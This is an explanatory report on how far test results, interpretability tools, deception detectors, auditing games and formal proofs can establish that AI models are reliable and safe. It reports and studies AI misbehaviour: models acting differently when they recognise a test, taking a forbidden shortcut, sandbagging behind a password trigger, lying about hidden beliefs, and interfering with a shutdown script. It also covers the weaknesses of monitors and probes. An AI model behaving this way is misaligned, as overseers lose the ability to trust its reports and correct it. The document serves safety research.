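GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. The simulation also gave better forecasts than OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better only where rates changed a lot, which is where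 a developer most needs a forecast.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Agents' environments are harder to simulate because the result of a command depends on files and services outside the conversation, and testing an untested model on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A judge model shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

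OpenAI later applied the method to Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. The 0.063% rate is less certain, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% for the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge model, which mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Infobae reports the company's concern that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

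Making tests more realistic does not reduce the number needed for rare failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Old conversations also don't include the things users will try only once a new model makes them possible. OpenAI says that tests for agents that work for hours should match real runs in length as well as content, and it has built some of its tests from failures it saw in use.

The best forecasts depend on private conversations that outsiders can't normally obtain. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough comparison of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another option for outsiders, a six-week project in which Transluce staff work inside OpenAI and examine how well its alignment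 tests capture deception and other misbehaviour.

### Changing what the model believes

Testers can also alter a model's beliefs about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. The easiest way is to tell it that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offers a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and one environment.

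Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model with this property could recognise every test without distorting the results. Invariance makes a measured failure rate easier to trust, but the rate can still be high. On peralice's task, Fable 5.1 came much closer to invariance than Fable 5.2 but also cheated more.

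Researchers can also suppress a model's belief that it is being tested, to see how it behaves when it suspects nothing. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined models' reasoning during tests for covert actions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce covert actions, and removing it could increase them. Anthropic instead suppressed a pattern of internal activity that separates tests from ordinary conversations, according to a passage from one of its reports on Claude quoted in a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, exceeding the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but staying below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase.

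These experiments can show that a test result depends on what the model believes, and roughly by how much. They are less useful as evidence for a failure rate, because a model with part of its internal activity suppressed is not the system customers use, and the suppression may leave some of the awareness in place.

### How reliably agents complete ordinary tasks

Agents often fail at the work people give them, even without attackers or any suspicion that they are being tested. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on software and research tasks and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

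Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple link between the two. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as in the formula R(t) = e^(−λt) for a machine with a constant failure rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

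S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 289 minutes on its original set of tasks. With a constant failure rate, setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would also give 94% success on 27-minute tasks, so the agent failed about three times as often as predicted (20% rather than 6%).

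Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate probably falls during a task. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. One possible reason is that an agent tends to fail early on tasks it cannot do at all, so the runs that last longer are mostly on tasks within its ability.

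The correction matters most at high reliability. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would complete tasks of about four minutes 99% of the time, and tasks of 25 seconds 99.9% of the time. A curve that allows for a falling failure rate can match both of METR's figures:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/289)^0.48)

On this curve, the 99% horizon is about 2.5 seconds. That number is not a reliable estimate, because it is extrapolated far beyond the two figures it is based on. But the two curves give the same horizon at 50% and differ by a factor of about 100 at 99%, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will perform where failures must be rare. These figures also do not estimate dangerous behaviour, since an unfinished coding task is usually harmless.

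Average success rates also don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, it will complete a given task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. If it always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, it will complete 90% of tasks eight times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. They also measure whether an agent's costs stay similar between runs and whether it takes similar steps, because varying steps make its work harder to audit. Consistent failures are easier to manage, since the operator can find them by running each task once and then keep the agent away from those tasks. An occasional failure on a task that the agent usually completes may take hundreds of runs to find.

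## Whether reading a model's internals can give high reliability

A model that recognises tests can behave well in every test and differently in use, so testers may learn little from its answers, however many they collect. But the developer also has a complete record of the arithmetic behind each answer. It consists of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. They hope that a deceptive model's computation would be much harder to fake than its answers.

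### What Amodei claims

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worries that even this may be too late, because he thinks extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

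Amodei gives no failure rate, and a method that detects most problems could still miss many. He also says that interpretability is not the only protection. Nanda wrote his 2025 reply to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, a view he once held himself. He later added a note that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim.

Training may teach a model to appear aligned without being so. Amodei argues that a scan can check for this independently only if it has not influenced the training process. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models directly on scan results. He also advises against consulting scans too often during one training run, because each change developers make in response leaks a little information about the check into the model and makes the check less useful.

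### Nanda's reply

Without a major breakthrough, Nanda expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to give high reliability for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. He accuses people who favour interpretability of demanding rigour selectively. He says they are right that behavioural tests can't rule out deception, but that they assume interpretability has no equally basic flaws.

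The first flaw he describes is that researchers miss things. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Each neuron therefore helps represent many concepts, and an important concept may be spread over many neurons. The tools for separating these concepts leave some of the activations unexplained, and researchers can misinterpret the rest. They also have no known correct account of what a model computes to check their interpretations against, so it is hard to tell how much they have understood.

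Proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is harder still. Researchers learn something definite if they find one, but if they don't, they may have overlooked it. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with many rare special cases and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable enough model might also learn to organise its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them. This is probably harder than faking an answer, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

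Nanda is not very confident in this forecast because it concerns research that nobody has done yet. He finds it especially hard to predict what many AI systems doing interpretability research could achieve. They might, for example, inspect every one of the millions of components that the tools extract from a model. He sees three options for superintelligence: not building it, relying on less capable automated researchers to find better methods first, or deploying it with safeguards that are not fully reliable and accepting the risk.

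### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest of the tools. It takes the activations x at one point in the model and computes a score,

s = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that examples labelled deceptive score high and honest ones score low, then set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A probe costs so little to run that an operator can apply it to every reply. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes".

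Probes can be very accurate on the kind of data they were built for. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used them to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by open models, reaching a maximum accuracy above 90%. They also repeatedly removed the direction in the activations that a probe relied on and looked for another. They found 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so a probe that uses a single direction may capture only part of the available evidence.

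A probe can mislead because it finds whatever correlates with the labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A deception probe could similarly rely on something that happened to accompany deception in its training examples. Researchers also have to decide in advance which concept to look for, and a model may use concepts that people would not think of. The paper's example is a small model that did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

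Setting a probe's threshold is another source of error. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million replies the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would miss 27% of deceptive replies, far more than the 0.1% implied by Nanda's figure of 99.9%.

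Probes also perform worse when the inputs change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports this problem with long texts and multi-turn conversations. A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well can still block none of the prompts that an attacker has altered.

Cooney and colleagues at AISI tested how well lie detectors work on lies that arise in different ways. They first instructed models to lie about trivia questions. They then trained 13 models to hide something without being told to. One assumed that the user was female and chose feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

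| Detector | Evidence it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test using instructions instead of training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on this version, which suggests that training caused its lower score in the original test. The other two detectors did poorly here too, apparently because this sort of lie was new to them.

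*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examined how much an auditor gains from seeing more of the model. Access to one hidden layer (one stage of the model's processing) was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, and further layers added little. For kinds of lie absent from the training data, extra access did not always help, but using a larger probe did.

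### Why a detector's miss rate is unknown

Engineers can measure a deception detector's miss rate only on examples they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for the kind of deception they worry about most, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve some end.

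Researchers can overrate or underrate a deception detector if they mislabel the cases they test it on. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may mislead people without planning to, as an opossum misleads predators by playing dead. In that case, a detector of deliberate deception should not flag it. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

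Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this approach is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must detect its real belief by some other means, so they can test detectors only on lies that are detectable in at least some setting.

They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that, with at least 95% probability, the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Even that claim would allow up to a 5% chance of error, fifty times the 0.1% allowed by Nanda's 99.9%.

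### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe looks for one concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder tries to list all the concepts that a model is using. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a feature. Because f is much longer than x, concepts that share neurons can each have a separate feature. Researchers, or another AI model, label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

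Error enters in several places. The difference between x and x̂, called reconstruction error, goes unexamined. A label can fit most of the texts that activate a feature and be wrong about the rest. Many concepts may also have no feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. According to the summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and have not lived up to early expectations.

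Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can check this account by changing a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had traced only a few circuits, all by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

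Even when an intervention works, researchers can misunderstand what it changed. Nanda gives the example of an earlier experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to Rome, so they seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that they had instead added a new association strong enough to override the old one. If someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The same mistake is dangerous when developers try to delete a model's knowledge of biological weapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

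### Running only the part that people understand

If researchers understood 99.9% of a model with 100 billion parameters, the remaining 0.1% would still be 100 million parameters, which could easily contain a mechanism that acts only in rare situations. The percentage also means little until somebody defines what it measures. An explanation that predicts the model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs could be wrong about every input that leads to a catastrophe.

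One reader of Nanda's argument proposed getting round this by running only the explained part of a model. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. That system might be good enough to do research, or to supervise other models while researchers try to understand more.

Nobody is close to being able to try this. Another participant in the discussion knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda raised a further problem that would remain even at 99.9%. A reconstruction built from features can carry information that isn't in their labels, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, so the unexplained mechanism could remain inside the supposedly explained part. He accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might solve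 this, but would still worry about what a huge number of individually sensible rules do in combination. He put the chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something into such a system at more than 0.1%, which is already more than his 99.9% figure allows.

The proposal requires researchers to show that they have removed the unexplained part of a model and that the rest still works, instead of showing that the unexplained part is harmless. Researchers who try to construct mathematical proofs from explanations of a model also need to limit what the unexplained part can do.

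### Audits of models with planted problems

In an auditing game, one team trains a problem into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the problem is, tries to find it. The result depends on the investigators as well as their tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. Amodei says that in a game of this kind at Anthropic, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

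*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill from testers. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell which were which. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

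The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so the blue team learned almost nothing from reading transcripts and questioning the models. Probes of the models' internals did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger. But they also gave false alarms on the decoys' odd habits, and the blue team couldn't tell which alarms to trust.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored a sandbagger's full performance. Because this training sometimes improved harmless models too, the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers could use it to remove sandbagging without knowing whether a model is sandbagging, at least for tests with clear right answers. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute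 cautions that the promising methods need more access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

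With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the internals did worse. Steering the target models' activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

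Interpretability helped in some cases. On one set of models, the agent detected hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two black-box tools reached 15 of 16. In other cases the autoencoder's features pointed to the right behaviour but the agent failed to draw the conclusion, which is a limit of the agent as much as of the autoencoder.

Taylor and colleagues found internals more informative than outputs, and Sheshadri and colleagues found the opposite, most likely because their red teams hid different behaviours. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, whereas the sandbaggers' outputs closely matched those of a model that really was weaker. This supports the basic argument for interpretability, that internals matter most when a model's outputs don't reveal what is hidden. The probes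 in the sandbagging experiment were still too unreliable to settle the question.

These experiments are also far too small to demonstrate high reliability. Taylor and colleagues say they can offer no statistical guarantees with ten models and one blue team. If an audit method found the problem in all 56 models of *AuditBench*, the arithmetic used for testing would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 5%. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability would require about 3,000 successes in a row, each on a model with its own independently hidden problem. Those problems would also have to resemble the ones that arise by accident in the most capable models, and nobody knows what those look like.

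### Reading the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of harmful intent. Nanda counts this as a black-box method because the monitor needs only text, but the method offers some of what people hoped to get from reading a model's internals.

In an example Nanda described to Wiblin, a model working on maths problems had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's team read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems, or treating the script as a possible part of the puzzle. They tested this explanation by instructing the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and its resistance fell to zero.

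A model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produces its answer. In other research that Nanda worked on, models sometimes gave inconsistent answers when a question swapped the order of the two things it compared, and wrote a plausible justification each time. Nanda considers perfect accuracy too strict a standard for safety, and asks instead whether a model could carry out a harmful plan without writing any of it down. This may be hard for difficult tasks, because the model needs the text to store its intermediate steps.

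In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, a model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well ahead of every other detector. The comparison favoured this detector because the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning. They also did not ask the lying models to hide anything from a monitor.

Nanda calls the ability to read a model's reasoning "very fragile". Developers could lose it through the way they train their models. A commenter who agreed with most of his essay thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control will reason in a form that people can't read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor's miss rate on one model will hold for the next.

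### What weaker evidence is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. An audit that would find such a goal 58% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance is now

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

If an audit would find the goal only 22% of the time, roughly the average across tools on the hardest *AuditBench* models, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the goal only from 10% to 8%. A clean result from an audit with a 99.9% detection rate would lower it to about 1 in 9,000. Clean results from today's audits should therefore reduce a developer's suspicion only a little, and they can't justify a claim of high reliability.

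A positive result can be worth much more, because people can check it by other means. If a feature or a probe suggests that a model is deliberately weakening its code, investigators can test for that behaviour. Nanda expects interpretability to be good at producing such unexpected hypotheses when a model has done something strange. He also recommends probes, which take little compute, as a first layer of monitoring that triggers a slower and more accurate check when it raises an alarm. A layer that often fails still helps if it tends to fail on different cases from the other layers. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

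This assessment may be too pessimistic. The experiments may underrate internals relative to outputs, because AI companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into training a test model to keep a secret. That effort could make a dangerous commercial model's outputs much less revealing, but it might affect the model's internals less. The red team for the sandbagging game also trained underperformance directly into its models. A model that decided for itself when to sandbag might have to reason about it, which would give investigators more to find.

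The detectors may improve as models do. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models, but only for lies told on instruction. Amodei notes that a year before his essay, researchers could not trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts. If AI systems take over much of this research, which Nanda thinks is reasonably likely before superintelligence, progress could be faster than either he or Amodei can predict. Those systems would also need supervision, and at first researchers would have only today's tools for it.

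## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

A model that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. A typical proof about a neural network establishes that the output has a property P for every input in a region X. The proof applies only to the exact parameters analysed, so a retrained network needs a new one. It doesn't cover inputs outside X, and it rules out only harms that would violate P.

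### Checking a small network

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, works through the network layer by layer:

1. The input region is −1 to 1.
2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1.
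3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.
4. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier has not proved the property.

The property is still true, because y is the distance of x from zero and never exceeds 1. Step 3 allowed both neurons to reach 1 together, which no single x can cause. So the verifier splits the region at zero and bounds y on each half separately. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0 and y is at most 1. The same holds for the other half with the neurons swapped, and the two halves together prove the property. Researchers call this branch and bound. The best tools also keep each bound as a linear function of the input instead of a fixed number, which preserves some of the connection between neurons and reduces the number of splits needed.

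Splitting on a neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Better software can't remove this problem entirely. Any 3-SAT logic puzzle can be translated into a small ReLU network that violates the property being checked exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

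### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on more than 3,000 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could solve it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

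| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets set rules across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label stays the same across a box of encoded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
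| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, such as the positions of the aircraft, and 300 neurons. When researchers first tried to verify their properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

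The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem for VGGNet-16, the largest network, but failed on 77 of 200 for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The people who set the transformer problems had simplified the networks to two or three layers, though they had also removed the easiest images. Language models are also transformers, and one with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times larger than these and about 700 times larger than VGGNet-16.

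Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for some caution because the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains almost no false properties that would expose a faulty proof. Verifiers are software and have bugs. The fourth-placed tool had 94 penalised answers and the winner had one. Many verifiers also model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run them, so a network can behave differently in practice on inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

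Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this training makes them less accurate. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave the winning tool 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. The tool ran out of time on 5% of them. One classifier labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and the tool could certify the correct label for 66.0%. A wider version of the same network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.3%. When Kaulen allowed changes four times as large, the first design labelled only 57.2% of images correctly, with 35.5% certified.

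### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's arithmetic, so it works at any size. To classify an input, the operator makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Call the most common answer A, and let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets it. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer remains A for every change to the input smaller than the certified radius,

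R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of a change to the input is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.

The formula follows from the worst case, in which a change of size r lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises that of the runner-up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These probabilities are equal when r reaches R, so A remains more probable than the runner-up for any smaller change.

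Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. VGGNet-16 takes images made of 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could stay within this radius by changing one number by just under 0.64, or all of them by about 0.0017, which is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

The guarantee combines proof with statistics, because the operator can only estimate p_A by sampling. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the answer A, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.999, which makes R about 1.5 when σ is 0.5. With 300,000 copies, R rises only to about 2.1. More noise also increases R, but the network then has to recognise noisier inputs.

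A certified radius guarantees little about harmful meaning because the distance between two inputs doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. Adding the word "not" to an instruction to delete some files is a small edit, but it should change what an agent does. An attacker can also reword a dangerous request so completely that it falls far outside any small radius but is just as dangerous. If the model's original answer was wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for every input within the radius.

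The sentence classifiers in the competition come from an attempt to verify that a classifier treats sentences with the same meaning alike. Their designers took sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and generated rewordings that kept the meaning. A language model turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. The designers treated each list as a point and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The property to be proved was that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The winning tool refuted 61% of these properties. But a point that breaks the property may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

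### Shorter proofs from explanations

Without an understanding of how a network works, a proof about it has to consider many cases separately, but that understanding may make it possible to cover them all with one argument. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by trying to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each of a set of one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers.

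The longest proof runs the model on every possible input, so its bound equals the model's accuracy. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, while ten numbers give about 10¹⁸. A shorter proof might use the explanation that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. The prover could check this for the 4,096 pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This takes much less computation, but the bound is looser.

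*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure as a program V(θ, E), which takes the model's parameters θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. A good explanation allows a short proof with a tight bound. Because the program checks the explanation against the parameters, a wrong one can't produce a false guarantee, but it will give a bound too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the bounds to grade explanations. Interpretability researchers otherwise lack a way to measure how much of a model's performance their account explains.

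The main obstacle was the part of the model with no visible structure. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way and add up to 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the model would almost always be right, but the proof fails. The problem compounds with each layer of a larger model. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones, but that would give up the certainty of a proof.

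Their models also lacked several components of a real language model. They proved only average accuracy on a precisely defined task, which does not limit how severe the failures can be.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Nobody can write down a property of a language model's text that means "causes no harm", because harm depends on what happens after someone reads the text. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose including those consequences in the proof. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

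- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range for each uncertain quantity. The specification might be that the probability of blood sugar falling to a dangerous level is below one in a million per year. The verifier would check a proof that the controller meets this specification for every patient the equations allow. The world model doesn't have to describe the whole world, but it should include every effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where it simplifies,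 it should overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

The proposal would give the kind of number that reliability engineers want, but the number depends on the world model. If the proof limits the probability of harm to p when the model is right, and the model has a probability q of being wrong, then

P(harm) ≤ p + q

If engineers prove that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a billion, but are only 99% confident in the equations behind the proof, they can claim only that the chance is at most about one in 100. To claim a lower chance, they need evidence about the equations, which has to come from experiments and experience.

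### Objections and replies

In one set of competition problems, tools must prove that a neural network keeps a small drone stable. Two tools solved all 80 problems. The drone in these proofs is a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight in two dimensions, and this model of the drone is unproved. The proofs hold for that approximation, but worn motors, faulty sensors or gusts of wind can take a real drone outside it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes checking during use whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model, so that operators learn when the proof may no longer apply.

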